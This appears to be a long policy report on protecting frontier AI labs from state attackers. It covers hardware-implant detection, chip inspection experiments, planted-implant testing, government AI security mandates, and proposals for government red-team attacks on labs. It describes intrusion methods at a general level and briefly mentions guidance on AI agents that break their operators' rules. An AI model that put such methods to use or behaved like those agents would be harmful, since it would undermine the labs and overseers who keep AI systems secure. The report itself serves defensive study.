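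CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt the tech firms' denials that China had hacked their systems. Bloomberg's sources maintained that the FBI had investigated the matter, and ITPro Today's *U.S. Agency Backs Tech Firms Denying China Hacked Their Systems* adds that, according to several people, Homeland Security might not take part in such inquiries. But Business Insider (2018) found that two months later no other journalists had corroborated Bloomberg's story. Rob Joyce, the NSA official who had led the agency's hacking unit, had seen no evidence for it either.

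Supermicro also commissioned an outside review, which found no malicious hardware on current or older motherboards. Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, identified the reviewer as the investigations firm Nardello. Three Supermicro executives, Liang, Weigand and Penumatcha, told customers that the result should end the accusations.

The review can't do that for outsiders, because the accused company paid for it and, as Fortune (2018) noted, published neither the report nor the reviewer's name. Even a flawless inspection of some motherboards can't rule out alterations to others. Still, the burden of proof lies with Bloomberg, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

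### Comparing a chip with its design

An altered circuit inside a chip is much harder to find than an extra coil in a typewriter. The best public experiment is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. They used four chips from successive generations, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. A red team made changes, and a blue team had to find them without being told what or where they were.

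Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the red team couldn't alter finished chips, so it altered the design files. It made ten changes at random positions in each chip's files, so that by comparison the real chip seemed to contain four added and six replaced logic cells, which are small standard circuits that each perform one operation. In total, the blue team looked for 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells.

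The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software then lined up thousands of images with the design files and compared them cell by cell.

| Chip | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | About 23 hours |
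| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | About 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also flagged 517 unaltered cells (about one in 6,600), few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms.

The three misses were all on the most advanced chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images and found all 24 replaced cells, including those three, but its method raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip.

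But the red team had chosen its changes at random, and a clever attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells with different functions that their method couldn't tell apart, including five pairs in the 28-nanometre design library. In a processor design that they never manufactured, swapping two such cells gave every program full privileges. As a remedy, a designer can avoid the confusable cells, which made the chip only 0.013 per cent larger in their test. A lab can't do this itself, but it could ask its chip supplier to.

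A lab couldn't use this kind of inspection to check its own deliveries. The blue team found changes only by comparing the chip with its original design, and a lab doesn't have the layout of Nvidia's chips, which is one of Nvidia's most valuable secrets. The inspection also destroys the chip, so the lab couldn't use any chip it had checked.

AI chips are also far larger than the ones in the experiment. The blue team spent 36 hours photographing less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, covers 814 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph a single H100, and the chip's finer features would require more detailed images. Specialised microscopes would be faster, but probably not fast enough to check a delivery of thousands of chips.

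X-rays can be used to inspect a chip without damaging it, but Dorschel and colleagues note that current methods either need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, or may not show enough detail. Thummala and colleagues propose a cheaper first check: measuring each device's power use while it runs a standard program, and setting aside any device that behaves unusually. They designed it for microcontrollers, which are much simpler than AI chips.

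Whole servers may be easier to protect than chips. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) cites earlier research that used radio waves to detect tampering inside a running server. A sensor like this might reveal that someone opened a server in transit, but it couldn't reveal changes made before it was installed.

### Why samples miss a targeted implant

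According to Thummala and colleagues, the most thorough inspections take days or weeks per device, so buyers usually apply them only to small samples or to devices they already suspect. Sampling works well for finding problems that affect many units. If 500 servers in a delivery of 10,000 contained a counterfeit part, a random inspection of 100 would have a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one affected server.

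A state may need to alter only one of a lab's 10,000 servers. Inspecting 100 of them would have a 1 per cent chance of finding the altered server, even if the inspectors never missed an implant. For a 95 per cent chance, the lab would have to inspect 9,500 servers, and if inspection destroyed them, it would have only 500 left.

However, one altered server may not be enough for the attacker. A frontier model's weights are usually spread across many chips, so most servers hold only a fraction of them. But some machines are much more valuable, such as those that manage encryption keys or control what leaves the network.

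A lab can exploit this by deciding at random, after delivery, which servers will do the most sensitive jobs. If 100 of the 10,000 will do them, an attacker who knew which ones would need to alter only one, but an attacker who didn't know would have to alter about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance that at least one ended up in a sensitive job. A random inspection of 100 servers would then also have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one altered server. Cisco's fake addresses were also meant to hide from the attacker which machine mattered.

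Random assignment won't protect specialised equipment, such as the few network switches at the edge of a closed network, because its purpose is obvious from the order. The lab should inspect every such device with a method that leaves it usable, such as X-raying the circuit boards and comparing the images with those of known good boards.

### Planting altered units

A lab doesn't know how many implants its checks miss, because it doesn't know how many there are. It can test its checks by planting some harmless implants. A few senior people would have certain servers altered and mixed in with ordinary deliveries, without telling the staff who check incoming equipment.

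Staff who check deliveries need something to compare them with. When the NSA sent replacement equipment to Moscow in 1984, it X-rayed every item first and kept a record. It sealed equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets couldn't copy, put microscopic marks on the staples in the outer wrapping, and fitted the trailers with light sensors that recorded when anyone opened the door. A lab could ask its suppliers for similar protection, then test whether anyone checks the seals and reads the sensors.

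Some of the planted alterations should be easy to find and others difficult. Testers might replace a seal with a slightly different one, load outdated firmware, or add a component that isn't connected to anything. With a carrier's help, they could also hold a pallet overnight at an unplanned stop and see whether anyone asks about the delay.

Suppose the testers plant 20 altered servers and the staff catch 12. The best estimate of the detection rate is 60 per cent, but with so few servers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. Even if the staff caught all 20, the true rate could be as low as 86 per cent, because staff with that rate would catch all 20 about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The testers should also count how many untouched servers the staff reject, because a lab short of chips will soon abandon a check that delays too many good servers.

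A test that uses planted alterations would cover only the kinds that the testers had thought of. The technician in Moscow in 1978 searched where he expected a change, and a lab's testers could make the same mistake when they choose what to plant. Staff who can spot a loose component may still have no way to detect a change inside a chip.

If the staff miss an altered server, the testers can continue with an assumed-breach test. They let technicians install the server in an isolated part of the data centre, where it tries to send out harmless data. An implant like the one in the NSA newsletter has to contact its operators before they can use it, so a network that blocks or detects unexpected connections could still defeat it.

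A real implant might be harder to notice than an imitation used in a test. The Soviet typewriter bugs transmitted in very short bursts on frequencies near those of local television stations, and their operators could switch them off while inspectors were in the building.

Planting altered units is also risky, because an employee who finds a real implant might assume that it is part of a test and ignore it. The testers should therefore keep a secret list of the altered units, and the lab should treat every discovery as real until someone has checked the list. The testers also need to recover every unit they planted.

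### Who could run the test, and who would have to agree

A private firm could run most of these tests with the right permissions. The simplest version needs only the lab's consent, because it uses servers the lab already owns. The testers alter a few, repackage them and send them through the loading dock as though they had just arrived. This tests whether the lab's checks catch tampered hardware, but not whether someone could intercept a delivery on its way to the lab.

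Testers can test the delivery route only if the companies along it agree. The server maker would have to supply altered units or let testers into its warehouse, and the carrier would have to agree to a staged diversion. None of these companies can authorise testers to break a customs seal. If the lab rents its computing, the cloud company owns and receives the servers, so it would also have to agree, and the test would mostly measure its checks rather than the lab's.

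Testing the foundry would be the hardest, because both the chip designer and the foundry would have to consent. They would have little reason to let one customer's testers alter a production line that serves many others.

Suppliers also have commercial reasons to refuse testing. Supermicro's shares fell about 40 per cent on the day of Bloomberg's report, and a leaked test failure could do similar damage. A lab that spends billions of dollars on servers might be able to insist on a right to test in its purchase contracts, but a smaller customer probably couldn't.

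A government could do some of what private testers can't. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the US Commerce Department map the supply chain for AI hardware, including shipping routes and the points where someone could tamper with it. Under his plan, CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get specialised facilities for attacking AI hardware, and the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead quarterly red-team exercises that include physical intrusion.

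The NSA has intercepted deliveries and searched for hardware tampered with in this way, so it is well qualified to run these tests, but labs also have reason to be wary of it. American agencies also have no authority over a foundry in Taiwan. The trackers in AI servers went only into shipments under investigation, and that justification would be hard to extend to a routine test of a lab that nobody suspects.

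An agency might help most by telling labs what real implants look like, so that testers could plant convincing imitations. Only six of the Soviet implants were in the typewriters that the NSA had shipped home. The other ten were found after the NSA had trained people from other agencies to look for them.

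## What do national agencies assess at AI labs today?

Government agencies already advise frontier labs on security and test what the labs' models can do. But in the United States, neither of the main mandates, a December 2025 law and a June 2026 executive order, requires anyone to attack a lab's defences and report whether they held. A presidential memorandum allows but does not require joint red-team exercises with willing companies.

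### The NSA's duty to give advice

The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI technology from theft by hostile states. The director must identify weaknesses that would let such a state steal or sabotage advanced AI, and the parts of the supply chain or development process that would help it most. The guidance also has to cover how to detect, respond to and recover from an attack.

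To write good guidance, the NSA would need to know how labs protect their weights, but Section 6601 lets the director work with companies only "on a voluntary basis". It gives the agency no right to demand documents, enter a data centre or attack a network, and it doesn't require labs to follow the guidance.

The director also decides which companies receive the guidance and can issue it at a classified level. Classified guidance could describe the methods foreign intelligence services actually use, making it more useful to a lab than public advice. But a lab that followed it couldn't tell customers or the public exactly what standard it had met.

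A separate bill in the US Congress, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), would have NSA staff review companies' security policies, interview experts and visit the places where companies develop AI. They would also work with a federally funded research centre that has studied how to protect models from states, a description that seems to fit RAND. The resulting "AI Security Playbook" would identify any levels of security that labs couldn't reach without substantial government involvement. The bill had not become law as of January 2026. Section 6601 omits the visits and the bill's requirement for a public version of the final report.

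Even the visits would not test a data centre's security, because a visitor can see the guards and locked doors but not whether a red team could get past them.

### A classified test of models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark to measure how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not require developers to get a license or approval for new models.

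Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but that Trump rejected it because he feared losing America's lead over China. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, pointed out that developers can't refuse the label even if they decline to take part. The NSA applies the label using a benchmark that developers can't see or contest.

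Under the order, the label does not require a lab to guard a new model's weights any better than before, even if the NSA finds that the model is highly skilled at hacking. The programme's detailed framework might add such a requirement, but the White House has kept the framework private.

The order's provisions on cybersecurity and insider risk set conditions on the government's access to models and do not check the labs' own security. They are meant to stop a model from leaking while officials have it. These conditions are needed because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns, gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

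The 30 days would also be too short for a serious test of a lab's defences, even if agencies wanted to run one. The European bank tests imitate weaker attackers, yet they allow nearly three times as long for the attack alone.

### Joint exercises with willing companies

Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum that comes closer to authorising a test of a lab's defences. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the NSA, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include:

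- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint "AI red-team exercises"
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies couldn't do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

The memorandum doesn't define an AI red-team exercise, so the term could cover tests of models, simulated attacks on labs or both. It plausibly includes attacks on labs, because the passage is about protecting AI technology and the other items on the list concern spies, staff and data centres. But an agency that tested only models could also claim to have done what the memorandum describes, and an agency that ran no exercises would not have disobeyed it.

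The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop these partnerships. The memorandum doesn't require them to publish the results of any exercise, or even to announce that one took place, so a joint attack on a lab could have happened without the public knowing. Until an agency or a lab describes one, the fact that the memorandum permits such attacks gives outsiders no reason to trust a lab more.

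The same memorandum asks the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence for standard methods of testing the AI that national security agencies use, including ways to verify "high-security AI systems". These methods might eventually cover a secure facility where a lab runs a model for the military, but probably not the clusters where the lab trains its next model for other users.

### How the programme runs

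Officials have said much more about getting access to models than about protecting them. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* explains that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba didn't name the companies involved or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model.

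The NSA has been experimentally using versions of Anthropic's Mythos to probe the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Defense One. Testing a lab's security would involve the same kind of work, but these networks belong to the military or to foreign states, not to AI labs.

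The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has worked with the labs for longer. Early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to share their models too. AI Law Wiki (2026) dates the announcement to 5 May 2026 and describes the work as pre-release evaluation of the models. If a lab's own report on a new model mentions testing by CAISI, it probably means that CAISI tested the model rather than the lab's systems, unless the report specifically describes a test attack on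 those systems.

The June order has made this work less visible. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. On 4 August the White House briefed companies on the finished framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later reported that it was still unpublished. In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations of models already under way, so it probably contains no hidden requirement to test labs' defences.

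The NSA has published a good deal of advice in the meantime. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* describes a March 2026 document on weaknesses in training data, models, software, hardware and outside services. In April the NSA (2026) joined Australia's cyber agency and others in advising organisations on adopting AI agents safely. The September warning about Chinese distillation followed.

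In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published the guidance aimed most directly at frontier labs, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It recommends ten voluntary practices, such as monitoring AI agents for unexpected activity, keeping evidence and notifying the government. The administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", so CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA's AI Security Center has become the Super Intelligence Security Center.

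That guidance deals with agents that break their operators' rules without instructions from anyone. Its definition of an incident excludes actions directed by an "adversarial source", so it would not cover a foreign intelligence service that took control of a lab's agent and used it to copy the weights. Some of the practices would still help against spies, because a lab with secure monitoring and good records would be more likely to notice an intruder.

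On its *Super Intelligence Security Center* web page, the NSA defines the centre's subject broadly enough to include the theft of models and training data. But the centre's stated mission is to promote the secure use of AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. On the page, the NSA invites companies to become partners but doesn't offer to test their defences.

### Influence without a legal power

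The lack of a legal power may matter less than it seems, because the government can pressure labs in other ways. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, as described earlier. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and that officials approved users one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the reporter that a company has practically no room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

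The NSA seems to play a larger part in this than the published texts suggest. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. The administration has also rejected or pulled back several models and asked labs to pause some research on breaking encryption. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models.

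All the pressure these journalists describe concerned models and research, and VandeHei writes that the labs still secure and police themselves. An administration with that much influence could probably also persuade a lab to accept a test attack on its networks, but informal pressure would be a poor basis for a credible test, because neither the lab nor the public would know what the agency was allowed to do or whether it had to report what it found.

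Voluntary cooperation also depends on good relations. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models, and Anthropic sued. The NSA obtained exceptions that let it keep using Anthropic's models, but a lab suing the Pentagon might hesitate to show a Pentagon agency how to reach its model weights.

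### What the Senate's intelligence bill would add

Congress is considering a larger role for the NSA's centre. Section 704 of S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would have the centre run a "test-bed", a secure computing environment where academic and private researchers could study AI security at a subsidised price. They could test companies' unreleased models there if the companies agreed. The NSA would use the results to advise those companies on security threats to their models. Companies would not have to follow the advice, and the section does not provide for testing the networks the models came from.

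Section 701 of the bill would come slightly closer to an assessment. It would set up a three-year pilot in which the NSA shared intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies that serve the intelligence agencies or the Pentagon. The NSA could choose participants partly by the maturity of their cybersecurity, so it might have to form some view of a lab's defences before admitting it. The NSA would also have to set up audits of how companies handled the intelligence it shared.

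However, a lab couldn't present its participation in the programme as proof of good security, because the bill states that participation is not a government certification or endorsement. The bill also exempts anything a company tells the government under the programme from public disclosure, which would encourage candour but prevent outsiders from seeing the information.

The committee reported the bill on 20 May 2026, and it went on the Senate calendar the same day to await a vote by the full chamber.

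| Text | Status | What agencies do | Closest it comes to testing a lab's defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 6601 | Law since 18 December 2025 | Write guidance against theft by states | Voluntary work with companies |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | Measure models' hacking ability | Nothing |
| NSPM-11 | Issued 5 June 2026 | Form security partnerships | Optional joint red-team exercises |
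| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Not law as of January 2026 | Write a security playbook | Visits to AI facilities |
| S. 4615 | On the Senate calendar from 20 May 2026 | Host tests of models and share intelligence | Possible checks on companies that want intelligence |

### Britain and the European Union

Britain divides the work in a similar way. The AI Security Institute tests models but has no legal power to demand access to them, while the NCSC advises organisations on cyber defence. Their work on the Zero Energy range measured how well OpenAI's models can hack and did not assess how well OpenAI protects them.

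Both British bodies could help test a lab's security. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and can draw on its knowledge of foreign attackers, while the institute has staff who understand AI systems. MI5's protective security arm also advises technology companies on guarding against spies and insiders. But most frontier labs keep their main systems in the United States, where a British agency would need the lab's consent and probably the American government's too.

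It is also unclear how much access allies will get under the American framework. Axios asked whether foreign governments could be among the "trusted partners" who see advanced models early, but the EU declined to comment and Britain didn't respond. The allies do coordinate their public warnings. In June 2026 the NSA published a statement by the heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance), urging quick action on the risks from AI.

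Unlike either country, the EU makes security a legal duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and their physical infrastructure adequately, so a lab that neglected its defences could be breaking the law even if nobody had stolen anything. The European Commission's AI Office can ask developers for documents and evaluate their models, and the Act provides for fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

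The EU's AI Office is a regulator and lacks an intelligence service's hackers and secret knowledge of foreign attackers. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the office would probably need a national agency's help to simulate an attack by a foreign intelligence service. The AI Act doesn't require the office to run such simulations, and no European law requires frontier labs to undergo the kind of red-team tests that are mandatory for the most important banks.

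## How would a government-led test of an AI lab work?

Several researchers think the US government should test frontier labs' defences by attacking them. No current mandate requires this. Under the most detailed plan, intelligence agencies would start with one or two labs that volunteer, and some labs might be required to take part within three years. The agencies' abilities are closer to those of a foreign intelligence service than any private firm's are. However, past exercises suggest that the agencies' lawyers might not let them use their best tools on an American company, and that the weaknesses they found might not be fixed.

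### A three-year programme

Banerjee and Aarne designed their plan mainly to test whether an attacker could tamper with a model. Such an attacker usually has to break into the lab's systems, then corrupt the training data or the model without being noticed. Few people are good at both, so the plan divides the work. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to reach the lab's training data, computing clusters and development systems. Private firms that specialise in machine learning, such as Gray Swan AI or Trail of Bits, would start with some of that access and try to sabotage or subvert a model.

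One or two major companies would volunteer for the pilot, which would let the agencies work out their procedures and earn the labs' trust. Two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, the government could require participation from frontier developers that hold federal contracts above a certain value or that it has designated as critical infrastructure.

The government would classify the results so that attackers couldn't use them as a guide, but would share anonymised lessons among the participating companies. If only two companies took part in the pilot, anonymising the lessons would do little to hide their source, because each company would know that any lesson it didn't recognise came from the other.

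Dividing the work between government agencies and a private firm makes it easier to find testers. But if the firm starts with full access to the training data, it may succeed only because it has access that no real intruder would get. The programme could avoid this by running the agencies' attack first and giving the firm only the access the agencies gained.

The private firms would also attack copies of the lab's systems, because corrupting a real training run could waste millions of dollars of computing. Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure that attacking copies is realistic enough. They also don't know how to test an attack on the first and longest stage of training. Behaviour planted at that stage would have to survive all the later ones, and if it did, the lab might have to restart the whole run.

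The agencies' half of the programme would test defences against weight theft equally well, because intruders who can reach the computing clusters are close to the weights.

### Other plans for government testers

Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which testers from the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would use zero-days and insiders' credentials, deceive staff and break into buildings. Labs would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. He argues that labs won't spend enough on security on their own because they would suffer only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state planted a backdoor to use in a future war, the lab's profits wouldn't fall in peacetime. A lab that spent heavily on security could also lose ground to rivals that didn't.

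*AI Security Priorities* argues that government testers can do better work than commercial ones because they can draw on intelligence about real attackers. It also says continuous testing may be more valuable than occasional exercises, and suggests following the model of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. A resident team at a lab could try the slow, quiet methods that a short test rules out. But it might grow too friendly with the lab's staff, which is one reason the commission limits how long its inspectors stay at one plant. Nevo is also a senior author of this agenda, so its support for government testing isn't independent of his own proposal.

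*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the NSA offer labs voluntary help in detecting threats, but doesn't go as far as proposing that the government stage attacks on them. It would have the NSA and CISA use AI to red-team only federal networks, and it favours private auditors accredited by the government for testing developers' models. Detection would show whether a real intruder is already inside a lab, which a staged attack doesn't.

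| Proposal | Who would act | What they would do at labs | How often | Would labs have to take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and Aarne | Intelligence agencies and private firms | Attack the infrastructure, and try to corrupt copies of models | Periodically | Not at first; some might by year three |
| *AI Security Priorities* | Government testers, or private ones with government help | Attack with knowledge of real adversaries | Perhaps continuously | Undecided, though the government could make spot checks |
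| Nevo | NSA, Cyber Command and CIA | Attack with zero-days, break-ins and deception | Quarterly | Undecided, though urgent repairs would be mandatory |
| Rosen and Covino | NSA | Look for real attacks | Undecided | No |

### The precedent of Eligible Receiver

Banerjee and Aarne model their programme on Eligible Receiver, the 1997 exercise in which an NSA red team attacked the American military. The NSA's director, Kenneth Minihan, wanted to show senior officers how exposed their networks were. Kaplan (2016) recounts in *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* that Minihan needed a year to get permission, partly because the Pentagon's top lawyer doubted that the test was legal. The NSA's lawyers relied on a 1990 presidential directive that allowed such tests if the defence secretary agreed in writing, which he did. Their one restriction was that the team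 could not use its top-secret tools on American networks.

The 25 testers prepared for three and a half months. The organisers had set aside two weeks, but the team penetrated the defence establishment's whole network in four days. Many computers had no password, or one as weak as "12345". Team members also searched rubbish bins for passwords. The hardest target was the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate, which the team got into after a tester rang its office, pretended to work in IT, and asked for the password. Kaplan writes that only one person in the department responded effectively, a technical officer in a Marine unit who took his server offline. The testers also came across real intruders, who were using French internet addresses.

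The scenario included attacks on power grids and emergency phone lines in American cities, but participants played that part as a tabletop game, and the NSA did not attack any private company's network. *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (Sobczak, 2015) reports that electricity companies were not included. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) adds that the exercise also had a physical part, in which role-players hijacked a ship at sea.

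The exercise had a clearer effect on the military's organisation than on its security. In December 1998 the Pentagon set up its first joint command for defending its networks. Martelle traces that command through several reorganisations to today's Cyber Command. But Herb Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, told Sobczak that the initial burst of activity soon gave way to other priorities. Military red teams were still getting into the forces' networks a quarter-century later.

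Eligible Receiver is good evidence that a government team can alarm leaders who have ignored earlier warnings. But the networks were badly defended and the testers used only commercial tools, so the exercise does little to show that such a team can imitate a top state attacker. If government lawyers restricted a test of an AI lab to commercial tools as well, the NSA's team could not use its secret zero-days and would lose much of its advantage over a private firm.

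### What CISA already offers

CISA, the agency that helps defend America's civilian networks, already runs red team assessments for organisations outside the federal government. It tests critical infrastructure operators at their request, gives each one a report, and sometimes publishes an account without naming the organisation. One test, which CISA described in 2024, lasted three months, according to GBHackers.

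CISA has a tougher version, called SILENTSHIELD, for federal agencies. The team attacks without notice, imitates a state attacker over a long period, and measures how long it could stay inside. The testers then work directly with the defenders. Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-193A)* (2024) reports that one such test in 2023 lasted eight months.

In August 2026 CISA published the results of two simultaneous tests, at a government body and a water organisation. The testers got into the government body through a web application that still had its default password (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*). They used the application to send deceptive emails from a trusted internal address, which gave them access to four computers. A badly configured system for issuing digital certificates then let them pose as administrators.

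The government body never noticed the testers. Its security staff were receiving thousands of false alarms. By reading the staff's email, the testers learned that the staff had looked at some of the alerts the testers caused, but couldn't work out who owned the system involved and dismissed them.

The water organisation detected the first attempts and isolated the affected computers within minutes. The testers then switched to an assumed breach, starting from inside the network. They found a password in an unprotected file and used it to take control of the organisation's whole network of Windows accounts. The defenders also caught some of this later activity (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*). At both organisations, the testers could also read employees' email through a gap in the cloud settings, a finding relevant to labs.

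A frontier lab could plausibly request a CISA assessment, because the US government counts information technology as critical infrastructure. But a good private team could have used most of the methods in the August tests. CISA's service is more useful as evidence that a government agency can attack a consenting private organisation, help it afterwards and publish the lessons.

### Legal authority over a private lab

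The main American law against hacking exempts the lawfully authorised activities of intelligence agencies. The exemption doesn't authorise those activities, so an agency needs separate legal authority. The 1990 directive behind Eligible Receiver concerned the government's own national security systems. The simplest basis for testing a private lab's systems is the lab's consent. Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies, also bars all of them except the FBI from most physical searches in the United States without consent. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA any "internal security functions", so government lawyers would have to decide whether helping to test an American company counts as one.

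The lab's consent has the same limits for a government team as for a private one. The lab also can't freely give an intelligence agency access to its users' private conversations, which are probably stored on some of the systems the testers would attack. The lab and the government could agree that the team would stay out of those records and copy a dummy file instead.

Making the tests compulsory would be harder. A federal contract could require a lab to accept them, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest, but a lab that objected strongly enough could give up the contract. Designating a lab as critical infrastructure wouldn't be enough either, because CISA tests critical infrastructure operators only when they ask.

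Congress could require such tests by law, as it has for nuclear power. Since 2005 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had to hold mock armed attacks on nuclear power plants at least every three years. However, those plants need a licence from the commission to operate, and AI labs need no such licence. The US Constitution's limits on searches could also be an obstacle. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that most businesses must have a chance to challenge an inspection before it happens, and said it had recognised only four industries as exceptions, including mining and gun dealing. A lab that used that right would know the testers were coming.

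### Too few testers and too few clearances

Keeping a 25-person team, the size of Eligible Receiver's, at each of five labs all year would take 125 people. If each of Nevo's quarterly exercises instead used as much labour as RAND's OC4 operation (100 people for a year), the five labs would need 2,000 full-time testers. Cyber Command's operational teams have roughly 6,000 people in total, and they already have other work. AI hacking agents would reduce the number of testers needed, but the agencies would still need people who understand AI systems, and *AI Security Priorities* notes that few assessors do.

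Geller (2026) reports in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that CISA is ending six services because it has too much to do. Tatyana Bolton, who runs an industry coalition, told Geller that "severe budget cuts" had forced the decision. These cuts make it unlikely that CISA could test several AI labs without more money, though they don't show that its red team is shrinking.

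The government could bring in outside experts. Rosen and Covino propose a reserve of specialists whom the government would vet and clear in advance, then call up as temporary employees. The proposed reserve is meant for AI emergencies, but the same people could help with tests.

Clearances would also be a problem inside the lab. If the government classified the results, the engineer who had to repair a weakness might not be allowed to read how the testers had exploited it. Nevo recommends faster clearances for key industry staff so that they can receive intelligence, which would help here too. Otherwise, the testers could write an unclassified version that listed what to change but not why. The engineer couldn't then check whether the repair had worked, so the testers would have to repeat the attack.

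*AI Security Priorities* suggests cleared assessors for a different reason: to protect the lab's commercial secrets. It also says labs shouldn't be able to use those secrets as an excuse to keep assessors away from important systems.

### Damage and repairs

During Eligible Receiver, the NSA's testers left only a harmless marker in most of the systems they entered, but in some they also deleted files and wiped hard drives. According to Sobczak, the agency that ran the networks took months to restore them fully. Similar damage at a lab could interrupt a training run or cut off service to paying customers.

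A lab that hires a private firm can require it to carry insurance and pay for some of the damage a test causes. Recovering money from the government would be harder. American law lets people sue the government for negligence but not for officials' policy choices, and a court might decide that planning a security exercise is a policy choice. The lab and the agency should therefore agree before the test on which systems are off limits and who pays if something breaks.

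Testers can also leave a lab less secure than they found it. In the assessment CISA published in 2024, its red team got in through a web shell, a program that gives remote control of a server. WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) reports that the web shell was left over from another organisation's earlier security test.

Someone also has to fix the vulnerabilities a test finds. When John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, heard the results of Eligible Receiver, he asked the assembled officers who was in charge of fixing the problem, and Kaplan writes that nobody was. The Joint Staff's briefing slides, *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, show that the NSA had by then given the agency responsible for the networks 80 per cent of its list of vulnerabilities, and that its experts were visiting the affected commands.

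A lab has a clearer chain of command than the Pentagon had in 1997, but it can't repair a flaw in a supplier's chip or a cloud company's software. A lab could also ignore the findings or drop out if the programme were voluntary. CISA can only recommend repairs to the private organisations it tests. Nevo's mandatory repairs would require a contract or a law, and an official with the power to enforce it.

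### Would government testers slow the labs down?

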